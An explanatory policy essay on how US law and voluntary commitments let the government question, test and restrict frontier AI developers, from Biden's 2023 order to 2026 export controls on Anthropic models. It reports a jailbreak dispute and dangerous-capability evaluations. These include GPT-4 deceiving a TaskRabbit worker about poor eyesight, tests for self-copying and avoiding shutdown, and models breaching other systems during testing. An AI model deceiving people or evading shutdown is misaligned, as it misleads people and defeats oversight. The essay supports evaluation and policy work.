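A compute threshold identifies companies for officials to question, but it does not oblige those companies to answer. President Biden's October 2023 order required answers under the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department already used to survey American industry. The Trump administration went much further in June 2026, when its use of export law led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide. Both statutes predate ChatGPT, so both cases help show what the government could have demanded of AI developers in 2022.

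### What companies had to report

Section 4.2 of Biden's order, published in the Federal Register, gave the Commerce Secretary 90 days to impose two reporting duties. One applied to companies that were developing, or had shown that they intended to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at tasks posing a serious risk to security, the economy or public health. BIS later gave examples of such tasks in a proposed rule, *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024), including helping non-experts make biological or nuclear weapons, automating powerful cyberattacks, and escaping human control through deception. A model still met the definition if its developer added safeguards to keep users from these abilities. Until the department set its own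 technical conditions, a compute threshold determined which models were covered.

These companies had to keep the government informed about:

- their current and planned training runs, and how they protected them from sophisticated attackers
- who owned and held the model's weights, and how they guarded them
- how the model performed in red-team tests, and what the company had done about any problems.

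The other duty applied to anyone, including an individual, who acquired, developed or possessed a large computing cluster. They had to report where it was and how much computing power it had.

The reports went to BIS. The Defense Production Act gives the power to require them to the president, but a 2012 executive order had delegated it to the Commerce Department, which had passed it on to BIS. Section 4.2 did not let the government reject a training plan or delay a release, so a company that truthfully reported that its model could help someone make a biological weapon would have fully complied with the section.

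On 26 January 2024, 88 days after Biden signed the order, BIS used a Cold War statute to send a compulsory survey to the companies it had identified as developing or planning such models.

### The power to question industry

Biden's order cites the Defense Production Act as a whole, but the 2024 proposal in the Federal Register specifically cites section 705. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise". He can inspect people's premises, take sworn testimony, and require people to keep records and submit reports. The information must be necessary or appropriate, in his judgment, for enforcing or administering the Act. This includes information for studies of how well American industry can support the national defense.

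BIS regularly surveys companies under section 705 at the request of other parts of the government, including the armed services, the Department of Homeland Security and NASA. A typical survey covers companies' employees, suppliers, finances, production and research, and sometimes includes questions specific to the industry. The bureau uses the answers to compare companies' performance and to warn of declining manufacturing capacity. Section 705 requires officials to keep the answers confidential unless the president decides that secrecy would harm the national defense.

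An American agency cannot penalise anyone for ignoring a questionnaire unless the White House budget office has approved it. BIS already had a general approval for its industrial surveys and planned to use it for the AI reports.

Congress had widened the range of subjects the bureau could ask about by expanding the Act's definition of national defense. *Executive Orders on AI* (Mehra 2025), a brief for the Mercatus Center at George Mason University, traces the changes. In 1950 the definition covered military and atomic energy operations. Congress added energy production in 1980, preparation for emergencies in 1994 and, after the attacks of 11 September 2001, the protection of critical infrastructure, including computer systems. The last changes, in 2009, were fairly minor.

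BIS could therefore have surveyed AI developers in 2021, without any compute threshold, if another agency had asked it to and someone had drawn up a list of companies. The 2024 proposal describes the January survey but mentions no earlier survey of AI developers. This counts against the explanation that officials lacked levers, and it also weakens the claim that they were waiting for a way to measure AI. They could have learned a good deal by asking each company what it was training, how much computing power it was using and what it had tested for.

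### The rule for cloud customers

A foreign developer can train a model without owning any chips by renting American servers. Biden's order dealt with this under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, which lets the president regulate foreign transactions once he has declared a national emergency. President Obama had declared one over foreign cyberattacks in April 2015. In January 2021, President Trump relied on that emergency to issue Executive Order 13984, which aimed to stop foreign hackers from hiding behind rented American servers. It called for cloud companies to keep records on their foreign customers.

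Biden extended that order in two ways, according to his own order in the Federal Register. Cloud companies would have to tell the Commerce Department when a foreign customer trained a large model that could be useful for cyberattacks. They would also have to ensure that foreign resellers of their services verified customers' identities. The checks covered a customer's name, address, means of payment, email address, telephone number and the IP addresses used to access the account. The department could exempt companies that followed good security practices.

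These duties were further from taking effect than the reports from American developers, because the order told the department only to propose regulations, within 90 days for training runs and 180 days for resellers. Little of the scheme was new. The emergency dated from 2015, and the plan to identify customers who rented servers dated from 2021. Biden's drafters added the question of whether those customers were using the servers to train a powerful model. The legal power did not cover American customers in either version, because the emergency concerned foreign attackers.

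### Whether Biden stretched the Act

Mehra argues that Biden used the Defense Production Act for something Congress never intended. On her reading, the power to ask questions exists to help the government carry out the rest of the Act, which is about supplying goods the country needs for its defense. President Truman used the Act to expand industry during the Korean War, President Ford to speed up the Trans-Alaska pipeline and President Reagan to support rare-earth mining. Trump and Biden used it to obtain ventilators, masks and vaccines. AI was not in short supply, since by her figures the AI market produced more than $214 billion in revenue in the year after the order. She thought the reports would mainly help officials design future regulations.

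Mehra also expected trouble in court. In 1952 the Supreme Court refused to let Truman seize steel mills during the Korean War, although he said the war required it. More recently, under the major questions doctrine, the court has been reluctant to find powers of great economic or political importance in old statutes that do not clearly grant them. Nor does Mehra accept every past use of the Act as a precedent. She thinks Trump went too far when he used it to keep meat-processing plants open during the pandemic, and so did Biden when he used it to relieve a shortage of infant formula.

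The current version of *The Defense Production Act of 1950* (U.S. Congress, 1950) gives Biden's defenders a good reply. Its declaration of policy directs agencies that buy for national defense to "continuously assess the capability of the domestic industrial base", in peacetime as well as in emergencies. Congress also found that military production depends heavily on the competitiveness of American industry and on its research and development. Neither passage requires a shortage, and officials could hardly find a shortage if they had to prove it existed before they could ask questions.

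Past practice also supports the reply. In most of Mehra's examples, presidents gave companies orders or money. The surveys BIS carries out under section 705 are a better comparison, and they cover ordinary matters such as investment and competitive outlook.

In its 2024 proposal, BIS argued that the armed forces needed the reports because makers of aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software were already using AI, so the government had to know how many companies could supply advanced models. It also warned that unreliable models could cause accidents and that enemies might disable or steal them. BIS justified its questions about biological weapons and self-replicating models by saying the answers would show whether the defense industry needed investment to counter such dangers. This last argument is a stretch. Officials had an obvious safety reason to ask whether a model could copy itself,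 and the industrial reason looks like a legal justification added by lawyers.

Mehra's complaint that the order pursued vague social goals, such as preventing discrimination, is weaker, because section 4.2 does not require companies to report on any of them. She also concedes that the wording of section 705 is broad, and thinks courts would probably accept an order that made AI companies disclose security weaknesses to guard against foreign adversaries. Biden's reporting duty already required much of this disclosure, so her disagreement with it is largely about the purpose he gave.

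Her argument from economic importance depends on how burdensome the reporting is. BIS estimated that companies would spend a total of 5,000 hours a year on the reports. It expected at most 15 companies to have to report, which would mean about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one person's work. Mehra thought the real burden might be greater, because companies could delay products while they complied.

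On balance, the Act fairly clearly supports a survey of AI developers, but it is a weaker basis for permanent reporting meant mainly to prevent catastrophes. Trump revoked the order before any court ruled on the question.

### From the 2024 proposal to the revocation

The January 2024 survey covered the industry at only one moment. On 11 September 2024, BIS published a proposal for regular reports. Each quarter, a company would email the bureau if it had carried out a covered training run, had acquired a covered cluster, or planned to do either within six months. The bureau would then send questions. The company would have 30 days to answer, 14 days to complete an incomplete reply and seven days to clarify anything unclear. A company that stopped covered training runs would have to confirm this for seven quarters before it could stop reporting.

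BIS expected between zero and 15 companies to qualify. The proposal dropped Biden's condition that a cluster's machines be in a single data centre, which had left a loophole. BIS planned a separate survey for models trained on biological data.

The public had until 11 October to comment, less than four weeks before the presidential election. Trump had promised to repeal Biden's order and did so on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. BIS had not yet issued a final rule, and less than a year had passed since the first survey. A later order, quoted in the U.S. Code's *15 U.S.C. Chapter 119*, required officials to review everything the government had done under Biden's.

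Because the reporting duty did not require a vote in Congress, Biden could impose it quickly and Trump could end it just as quickly. A final rule would have lasted somewhat longer, since an agency normally has to publish a proposal and invite comments before repealing one. It would still have been vulnerable, because BIS cited Biden's order as part of its authority. The bureau might also have moved faster. The 2022 chip controls took effect while the public was still commenting on them, but the Commerce Department chose the slower procedure for AI reporting and ran out of time.

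Section 705 did not change through all this, so a later president could order the reports again without asking Congress, provided the Act remained in force. Congress had let the Act lapse before, in September 1990, so it was not in effect during the Gulf War.

### The dispute with the Pentagon in early 2026

The Defense Production Act next came up in a dispute over military contracts. The Defense Department wanted to use Anthropic's Claude models for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow their use for lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. According to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company at a meeting on 24 February that it had three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply-chain risk or might use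 the Act to make it provide its models without the restrictions.

That threat was close to the use of the Act that Fischer and colleagues had found hard to imagine in 2021. Congress wrote the Act's power over contracts to determine which orders a supplier fills first. It is much less clear that the president may also rewrite the supplier's terms of use.

Hegseth and Trump instead declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordered federal agencies to stop using its products and barred defense contractors from doing business with it. Anthropic sued in California under one procurement law. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sues US Government Over Supply Chain Risk Label* reports that the company brought a second challenge in a Washington appeals court.

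On 27 August the California judge ruled that the government had unlawfully punished Anthropic for criticizing it publicly, had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and had violated the procurement law. She noted that the government had conceded Anthropic's models were no riskier than other AI models whose workings are opaque. Her ruling did not decide the separate challenge in Washington.

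### The export order of June 2026

On 9 June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model with added safeguards against hacking. A person close to the company told Reuters reporter Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 and had approved its release. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, that the company would need a licence to export or transfer Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to any foreign person, anywhere in the world. The requirement covered foreign customers in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees.

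Anthropic had no reliable way to sort its users by nationality, so it switched off both models for everyone within hours. The letter's threat of prosecution, described in PYMNTS's *Commerce Department Threatened Anthropic With Criminal Charges Over AI Models* (2026), gave it good reason to hurry. Cyber Security News (2026) adds that the requirement was to last until BIS sent another letter changing it.

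The government was worried about a jailbreak, a way of getting around a model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had shown that the jailbreak could turn Fable 5 into a working cyber weapon. He said officials asked Anthropic to repair the model or withdraw it, and the company refused. Anthropic replied that the method was narrow and had exposed only minor flaws that the government already knew about and that other public models could also find. More than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed a letter supporting the company.

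Bloomberg published Lutnick's letter on 16 June, so the legal basis is public. As Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains, it cites two provisions:

- Section 4817(b)(1) of the US Code's title 50 comes from the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It lets the department set interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security.
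- Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets BIS tell a company that it needs a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia.

The first provision is in the same part of the law that led to the 2018 review of emerging technologies, which produced almost no controls on AI. This time the department used an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that immediately imposes a licence requirement on one company. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026) notes that the department had sent such letters fairly regularly to companies selling chips and chipmaking equipment to China, but never one this broad.

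The letter did not fit either provision very well. The rule on military intelligence applies to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered Canadians as well as Russians. The 2018 statute requires consultation between agencies and public notice before the department identifies an emerging technology. In Office of Rep. Liccardo's *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), four House members from both parties asked whether officials had done either. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, later told a House committee that there had been no interagency review and that the law did not require one for this kind of letter, according to S&P Global (2026).

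Lutnick partly relented on 26 June. In a second letter, quoted in Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026), he allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 and wrote that Anthropic had promised to work with the government on standards and releases. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners (Semafor, *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*). The department lifted the remaining restrictions on 30 June (Miller, 2026, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*), and customers began to regain access the next day (Stanciuc, 2026, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return*).

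The order lasted 18 days, but it probably gave the government more leverage over AI developers even after it ended. Ten days before the first letter, Trump had signed the order that set up voluntary reviews of new models. At the July hearing, a congressman doubted that the government could compel the next developer to take part in these reviews. Kessler answered that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

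### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Export law clearly covers sending a model's weights to a customer in another country. Under the deemed-export rule, it might also cover showing the weights to a foreign employee in California. Lutnick's order went further and treated ordinary use of a model as a release of it.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that this is a considerable stretch. A Fable 5 user sends a question over the internet and receives an answer. The weights stay on Anthropic's servers, and the user never sees them or the model's code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that merely having potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal how the technology works.

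The department might reply that users can extract a model's abilities through distillation, which means training another model on its answers. The essay compares this with ordinary software, which programmers write as source code and computers run in a translated form called object code. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from object code to something like the original, yet under the regulations, giving object code to a foreigner in the United States is not an export. Like that process, distillation is slow and imperfect, so it seems odd to treat it more strictly.

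The comparison with object code is persuasive, but the government was less worried about copies of Fable 5 than about what hackers could do with its answers. Rozenshtein suggests a theory that fits this concern better. The regulations define technology to include information needed to develop or use other controlled items, and some hacking tools are controlled items. An answer that explains how to build one might therefore count as technology, and the user does receive the answer. This theory would justify controls on dangerous answers, but Lutnick's letter named the two models, not any particular kind of answer. To defend a ban on all foreign use, the government would have to show that Anthropic's safeguards could not stop the dangerous answers, which was the point the two sides disputed.

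The government's past statements also weigh against BIS having power over remote use. Mayer Brown points to advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which BIS said that using software on someone else's servers is not an export if the user receives no code or technology. The opinions were still on the bureau's website in June 2026. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act in January 2026 to give BIS this power. Although legislators sometimes pass a law to confirm a power an agency already has, BIS had said for years that it lacked this one.

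Other laws would not have solved the problem. Treasury sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services under the 1977 emergency powers statute, but it exempts "informational materials", which might include a chatbot's answers. BIS could have put advanced models on its public control list, but the Trump administration had rescinded the rule that created a category for model weights.

A customer soon took the argument to court. Legion LegalTech, a Californian company that makes software for lawyers, employs developers in Canada who had lost access to Fable 5. The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026) reports that the company sued on 23 June and asked a judge to set the order aside. The government withdrew the restrictions a week later.

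The legal case for the order was therefore strongest for the weights and weakest for ordinary customers. But a rule limited to the weights would have left the public service running and mainly affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, including some who might have been needed to repair the safeguards.

### Whether the government could have done this in 2022

Most of what Lutnick used was available when OpenAI released ChatGPT.

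| What the June 2026 order relied on | Position in November 2022 |
|---|---|
| Power over emerging technologies | In force since 2018 |
| Rule on military-intelligence users | In force since early 2021 |
| Private letters imposing licence requirements | An established method, used for chips |
| Treating use of a model as an export | Untested, and contrary to three BIS opinions |
| Ability to withdraw a model | Available where the developer ran it on its own servers, as with GPT-3 |
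| Evidence that a model was dangerous | Very little |
| A government body that tested frontier models | None |

Neither the law nor the technology of 2022 would have prevented a similar letter about GPT-3. An order would have faced the same objections about prompts and exports, but they would have been no stronger than in 2026. If anything, the government's legal position was slightly better in 2022, because the House had not yet passed a bill implying that BIS lacked power over remote use. OpenAI could also have switched GPT-3 off, since customers reached it over the internet.

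Officials lacked a reason to send it. They could not plausibly have claimed that foreign spies would gain much from GPT-3, which had nothing like Mythos 5's ability to find and exploit unknown flaws in software. They also had nobody whose job was to check. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that the technical assessment of Fable 5 fell to the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at NIST, and no such centre existed in 2022. This supports the explanation that old powers went unused until measurement improved. But testing did not settle the matter in 2026 either, because the government and Anthropic looked at the same jailbreak and disagreed about whether it was serious.

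Some lawyers had doubted that the 2018 statute was a good tool even before Lutnick used it. Cremean (2026) applied the statute's three-part test to AI and concluded that controls would have marginal benefits at best. A similar letter would also have little effect on a model whose weights anyone could download, because the regulations exempt technology that is already widely available to the public and downloaded copies cannot be recalled.

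The order affected American customers only by accident. Lutnick claimed no authority over Anthropic's service to Americans, which export law does not cover. The government had been trying since 2021 to get cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. With a reliable system of this kind, Anthropic could have cut off its foreign users and continued to sell to everyone else, which would have made the order much less effective as a domestic shutdown.

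The lack of a better tool also did harm. The order was meant to improve security, but it interrupted some safety testing because Britain's AI Security Institute lost access to the two models while evaluating them. Rozenshtein thinks Congress should create a proper licensing system if the government means to switch frontier models on and off. Amodei had proposed something similar days before he received the letter. He wanted the government to be able to block a model that outside assessors found too dangerous, with protection against political favouritism and arbitrary decisions. The export regulations let officials block a model without an outside assessment or those protections.

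## Voluntary testing commitments and their precedents

The government can avoid arguments about the reach of old statutes if companies agree to do what it wants. It obtained its first promises about frontier models this way in July 2023, three months before President Biden's executive order. Voluntary commitments needed less legal authority than any other 2023 policy tool, so they are the easiest to imagine the government using in 2021. It is less clear that a promise to test models for dangerous abilities would have been very useful before anyone had tried such testing.

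### What the companies promised

The seven companies made eight promises, set out in The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023). Three of them concern testing:

- Companies would have their own staff and outside experts red-team every major new model within the agreed scope. They would pay particular attention to biological, chemical and radiological weapons, cyberattacks, the use of tools and physical systems, self-replication, and societal risks such as bias.
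- They would work toward sharing information with each other and with governments about dangerous capabilities and attempts to get around safeguards.
- They would publish a report on each significant new model, including its safety evaluations, but could withhold details of dangerous capabilities that would be irresponsible to disclose.

The other five promises covered securing model weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws, identifying AI-generated sound and images, researching societal risks, and using AI on problems such as cancer and climate change.

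The companies did not promise to delay a release if a test went badly, or to let officials examine a model. A company that found its model helped amateurs make a weapon could have reported this discreetly, released the model anyway, and arguably still kept all three promises about testing.

A president can invite a company's chief executive to the White House and announce what the company has agreed to do without a statute, but he needs one to punish the company for failing to test its products. Biden had met AI executives in May and told them they were responsible for the safety of their products, according to WilmerHale's *Leading Tech Firms Agree to White House’s AI Safeguards* (2023). The law firm also notes that many AI companies already practised red-teaming, so keeping the promise to test required little more of them than continuing that work. A company that publicly broke its word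 might still have faced legal trouble, because the Federal Trade Commission can act against firms that deceive consumers.

Both the companies and the White House treated the commitments as temporary. The companies intended to keep them until regulations covered much the same issues. When eight more companies joined in September, the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) called the commitments "an important bridge to government action". Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in the center's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) that they were a valuable first step but had to lead to binding rules.

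### Three earlier schemes

Governments had negotiated similar promises before. The table compares three of them with the AI commitments on each of the four parts of a working policy tool.

| Scheme | Basis for acting | Trigger | Measurement | People to do the work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cryptography review, from 1981 | Researchers' consent | A new paper on cryptography | Expert reading of the paper | National Security Agency (NSA) staff |
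| EU disinformation code, 2018 | Companies' signatures | Signing the code | Companies' own reports, without common indicators | European Commission officials and national media regulators |
| US cybersecurity pledges, August 2021 | Public pledges at a White House meeting | Each company's own pledge | Money spent and people trained | Nobody in particular |
| AI commitments, July 2023 | Companies' agreement | A model beyond the 2023 frontier | Red-teaming, with methods still under development | Company staff and outside experts |

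The NSA's review scheme was the most complete, because the agency employed some of the world's best cryptographers, who could tell whether a paper gave away anything important. It also followed several years of pressure. In 1977 an NSA employee warned an engineering society that publishing research on cryptography might break the rules on arms exports. The following year the government imposed a secrecy order on an invention by the computer scientist George Davida, then withdrew it after protests. In 1981 a study group of academics and an NSA representative recommended voluntary review, although Davida, who was a member, dissented.

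Facebook, Google, Twitter and Mozilla signed the EU's Code of Practice on Disinformation in October 2018, along with advertising trade bodies. Their promises included labelling political advertisements and closing fake accounts. The Commission had said it might regulate if they did too little. When it reviewed the code in 2020, it found that companies applied the promises unevenly and that the code lacked common indicators for comparing them. A stronger code in 2022 added more detailed reporting requirements, which provided a reasonable way to measure the promises about four years after companies first made them. The EU later connected this code to the Digital Services Act.

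The cybersecurity pledges of August 2021 are the closest precedent. Biden invited the heads of Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft to the White House, along with banks, insurers and utilities. Google promised to spend $10 billion over five years and Microsoft $20 billion, while IBM said it would train 150,000 people. The pledges included specific figures, but it was hard to judge how much they added, since a company might have planned some of the spending anyway.

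### What companies could have promised in 2021

Amazon, Google and Microsoft made public promises to President Biden in August 2021 and again in July 2023. He could have raised AI at the 2021 meeting, since OpenAI and Google were already training large language models. The list of signatories would have been different, because Anthropic was only a few months old and Inflection did not yet exist.

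Most of the promises AI companies made to the White House in 2023 would have made sense in 2021. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) breaks the eight promises into 30 actions to check whether companies carried them out. Only five of the 30 are directly about testing for danger: internal red-teaming, external red-teaming, coverage of all the listed risks, publication of safety evaluations, and publication of adversarial test results. A company in 2021 could have restricted access to its model weights, paid outsiders to report flaws, or published a model's known limitations. In February 2021, Adobe, Microsoft and others founded a coalition to develop technical standards for tracing the origin of images and recordings.

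Companies could also have promised useful tests. Microsoft had run an AI red team since 2018. OpenAI had given outside researchers early access to GPT-2 in 2019 to study how people might misuse it. Ben Buchanan, who was working in the White House by 2023, had co-written a CSET study, published in May 2021, that tested how well GPT-3 could produce disinformation. The researchers asked the model to do tasks such as writing posts to support a false story or to divide social groups, and found that it did some of them well with human help. A promise to run tests like these on every new model would have been specific and affordable.

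Tests of whether a model could help with biological weapons or replicate itself were much less developed. A company asked in 2021 to commit to such tests could fairly have replied that it didn't know how to run them.

### From security red-teaming to tests of dangerous capabilities

Red-teaming comes from military exercises and computer security. Red-teaming a chatbot means trying to trick it into ignoring its safeguards or revealing private data. The White House arranged a large public exercise of this kind at DEF CON, a hacker convention, in August 2023.

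A dangerous-capability evaluation examines what a model could do if its safeguards failed. If a security tester persuades a chatbot to answer a forbidden question about a virus, they have found a flaw and can stop there. An evaluator of dangerous capabilities still needs to know whether the answer would help a person make the virus. This requires a biologist's judgment and preferably a comparison with what the same person could learn from a search engine. The evaluator might also ask the developer for a version without safeguards. The July 2023 commitments used "red-teaming" for both activities, so a company could do only the easier one and believe it had kept its promise.

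The newer kind of test developed both before and after ChatGPT's release. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to examine GPT-4 in August 2022, three months before ChatGPT appeared, and eventually used more than 50, in fields including cybersecurity and biological risk. It also gave early versions to the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that wanted to know whether the model could acquire money, copy itself to other computers and avoid being shut down. The centre let the model run code and plan a series of steps, and concluded from preliminary experiments that it was ineffective at these tasks. In one exercise, the model got a worker on the website TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle meant to keep out bots, after claiming to have poor eyesight. The centre did not test the final version of GPT-4, so its result was provisional.

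OpenAI published an account of these tests when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. Two months later, researchers from Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and other organisations proposed a general approach in *Model evaluation for extreme risks*. They distinguished tests of whether a model could cause extreme harm from "alignment evaluations", which test whether it tends to use its abilities that way. The capabilities they wanted to test included cyberattack, deception, weapons acquisition and self-proliferation. They argued that developers should use the results to decide whether to continue training a model and whether to release it, and warned that testers could miss dangers.

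The White House commitments followed about eight weeks later and covered several of the same abilities, but omitted the researchers' advice on what to do with the results. Some companies accepted a version of that advice at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They promised to define the levels of risk they would consider intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risks below those levels.

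### How far companies kept their promises

Biden called the commitments "real" and "concrete" when he announced them (The White House, *Remarks by President Biden on Artificial Intelligence*, 2023). Wang and colleagues found many of them too vague to judge with confidence. They scored all 16 companies that had signed by July 2024, when Apple joined, using only what each company had published about itself by the end of that year. A company received one point for each of the 30 promised actions that its documents showed it had carried out. Two researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, or 75.6 per cent. The whole team settled the rest by discussion.

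The companies scored 53 per cent on average. OpenAI scored highest, with 83 per cent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Apple scored 13 per cent. The seven original signatories averaged 69 per cent, and the eight that joined in September 2023 averaged 45.

For catastrophic risk, the testing results were worse than these averages suggest. Only OpenAI and Anthropic had red-teamed their models for all the risks on the White House list. Wang and colleagues also credited only these two companies with sharing non-public information with the government. The credit was based on agreements the companies signed in August 2024, so by the same standard no company would have received this credit in the first year.

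Companies scored lowest on the security of model weights, averaging 17 per cent. The paper also gives this average as 22.9 per cent, but the lower figure matches its company scores. Eleven companies scored zero out of three, three scored two, and the remaining two must have scored one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

A company could score low without breaking its commitments. The companies had promised to publish reports but had not otherwise agreed to make their compliance public, and some had good security reasons not to disclose how they protected their model weights. The July promises about particular models also covered only models beyond the 2023 frontier, so a company with weaker models had promised less. High scores can mislead too. Companies averaged 92 per cent on identifying AI-generated sound and images, but several earned full marks because they made no models that produced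 either.

The study also cannot show whether the commitments changed companies' behaviour. OpenAI and Anthropic might have tested their models just as thoroughly without them, and companies that already had good practices may have been quickest to sign. Wang and colleagues recommend that, six months after making a commitment, companies report what they have done, partly so that outsiders can judge whether their behaviour changed.

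*MIT Technology Review* published an earlier review on the first anniversary of the commitments, based on what companies told a journalist. Six of the seven original signatories replied. According to Wang and colleagues, the review found progress on red-teaming and watermarking but less evidence of information sharing or public reporting. The two studies broadly agree despite using different evidence, which makes the pattern more believable.

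### From promises to access

Other governments soon used the American text as a model. The G7 countries published a code of conduct for AI developers on 30 October 2023, the day Biden signed his order and about three months after the White House commitments. Buchanan told CSIS that the code was "built heavily upon the voluntary commitments". It has 11 commitments, but companies did not sign it as they had the White House version.

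In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to let NIST's safety institute examine major new models before and after release, giving the government access that the original commitments had not included. Buchanan told CSIS that company employees had welcomed the government's help because it had experts on biology, while they knew little about how AI might affect biological risks. That expertise gave companies a practical reason to volunteer, and a similar offer might have appealed to them in 2021 if the government had had a team to make it.

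The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not require anyone to publish the results and left out other frontier developers. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed their own agreements in May 2026, according to AI Law Wiki (2026).

### The classified benchmark of June 2026

Trump's order of 2 June 2026 made voluntary testing more formal. Klare (2026), in *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*, attributes the change of policy partly to Anthropic's Mythos model and its hacking abilities. Officials had considered stronger measures. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reports that Kevin Hassett, the president's chief economic adviser, suggested licensing models much as the FDA approves medicines. Technology companies and others in the White House objected. An earlier draft of the order would have given the government 90 days with each model.

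The published order, in Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), works in several steps:

1. Officials develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities" and decide what result makes a model a "covered frontier model".
2. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building meets that definition. The director of the NSA decides, after consulting other officials.
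3. If the model is covered, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners".
4. The developer and the government may together choose which partners, such as operators of critical infrastructure, get the model early.

Nothing in this part of the order authorises compulsory licensing.

A developer could check Biden's threshold of 10²⁶ operations before training, but the benchmark requires a working model to test, and the developer cannot know the passing score in advance. However, the benchmark measures the danger directly. A small model trained to break into computers would fall below 10²⁶ operations but could still be covered, while a much larger one with no hacking ability would not be. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, calls this a sturdier foundation for reviewing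 models than Biden's order.

Keeping the test questions secret stops developers from training a model to get a convenient score on them, and it means the government doesn't have to publish a list of useful cyberattacks. In CNAS's annotated copy of the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), James Sanders finds it unusual to classify the whole process, because testers who keep their questions secret routinely publish their methods and results. He adds that officials still have to choose between a fixed threshold and a rising one, as they do with compute. Secrecy lets them make that choice without explaining it, so outsiders have to trust them.

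The order is also narrower than the 2023 promises. It covers cyberattacks but not biological weapons, and it applies only to models that companies plan to release. Sanders points out that AI companies also use models internally, for example in research, and might do so more to avoid a review. Nolan (2026) reports in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy* that by early August 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta had each disclosed that a model had breached another company's systems during safety testing. A government review shortly before release could come too late to prevent accidents like these.

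Officials finished the detailed framework by the order's deadline of 1 August. The order requires secrecy only for the benchmark, but the administration decided to show the framework only to participating companies, according to Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026). Companies not invited to the August meetings did not know what it contained. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) listed what remained unclear, including which models it covers, so a small developer could not tell from public information whether the framework applied to its models.

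### How voluntary the reviews are

Ten days after signing an order that ruled out compulsory licensing, the Trump administration used export law to force two Anthropic models off the market. The order's assurance did not prevent this because it limits only what officials may do under that part of the order, not their other powers. OpenAI then limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, which its chief executive, Sam Altman, called "bad news". It received approval for a broad launch in July. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that the reviews are voluntary in name only, since every developer has seen what happened to Anthropic.

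The think tank is a frequent critic of Trump, but it is probably right about the effect on companies. Caleb Withers makes a similar point in a CNAS commentary written before the export order but after the government had labelled Anthropic a supply-chain risk. A company can still refuse, and the legal basis officials would need to punish it might not survive in court. In the Atlantic Council's *Reading between the lines of Trump's new executive order on AI*, Tess deBlanc-Knowles expects the opposite problem, that a developer might rush a model to market without waiting for the government.

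Cryptographers faced similar pressure in the 1980s, when they agreed to voluntary review after the government had tried secrecy orders and warnings about export law. In both cases, officials had some legal power over the people they were asking to cooperate, but its limits were uncertain. A voluntary scheme let both sides avoid testing those limits in court.

### Whether a promise means anything without a test

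On one view, voluntary commitments were always available as a policy tool because a government only has to get companies to agree to them. The August 2021 pledges are good evidence for this view, since the same president obtained promises from several of the same companies more than a year before ChatGPT. On the opposite view, a promise to test for something a company cannot measure is empty, so the testing commitments had to wait until dangerous-capability evaluations existed.

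The second view is partly right about biological weapons and self-replication, but these were a small part of what companies promised. It also depends on the assumption that companies had to wait for others to develop the tests. In the July 2023 text, companies committed to research on better evaluations, and the first outside tests of GPT-4 required experts and access to the model more than a scientific breakthrough. OpenAI could have arranged something similar for GPT-3. Testers would probably have found the model harmless in most respects, but they would have had two more years of practice before GPT-4.

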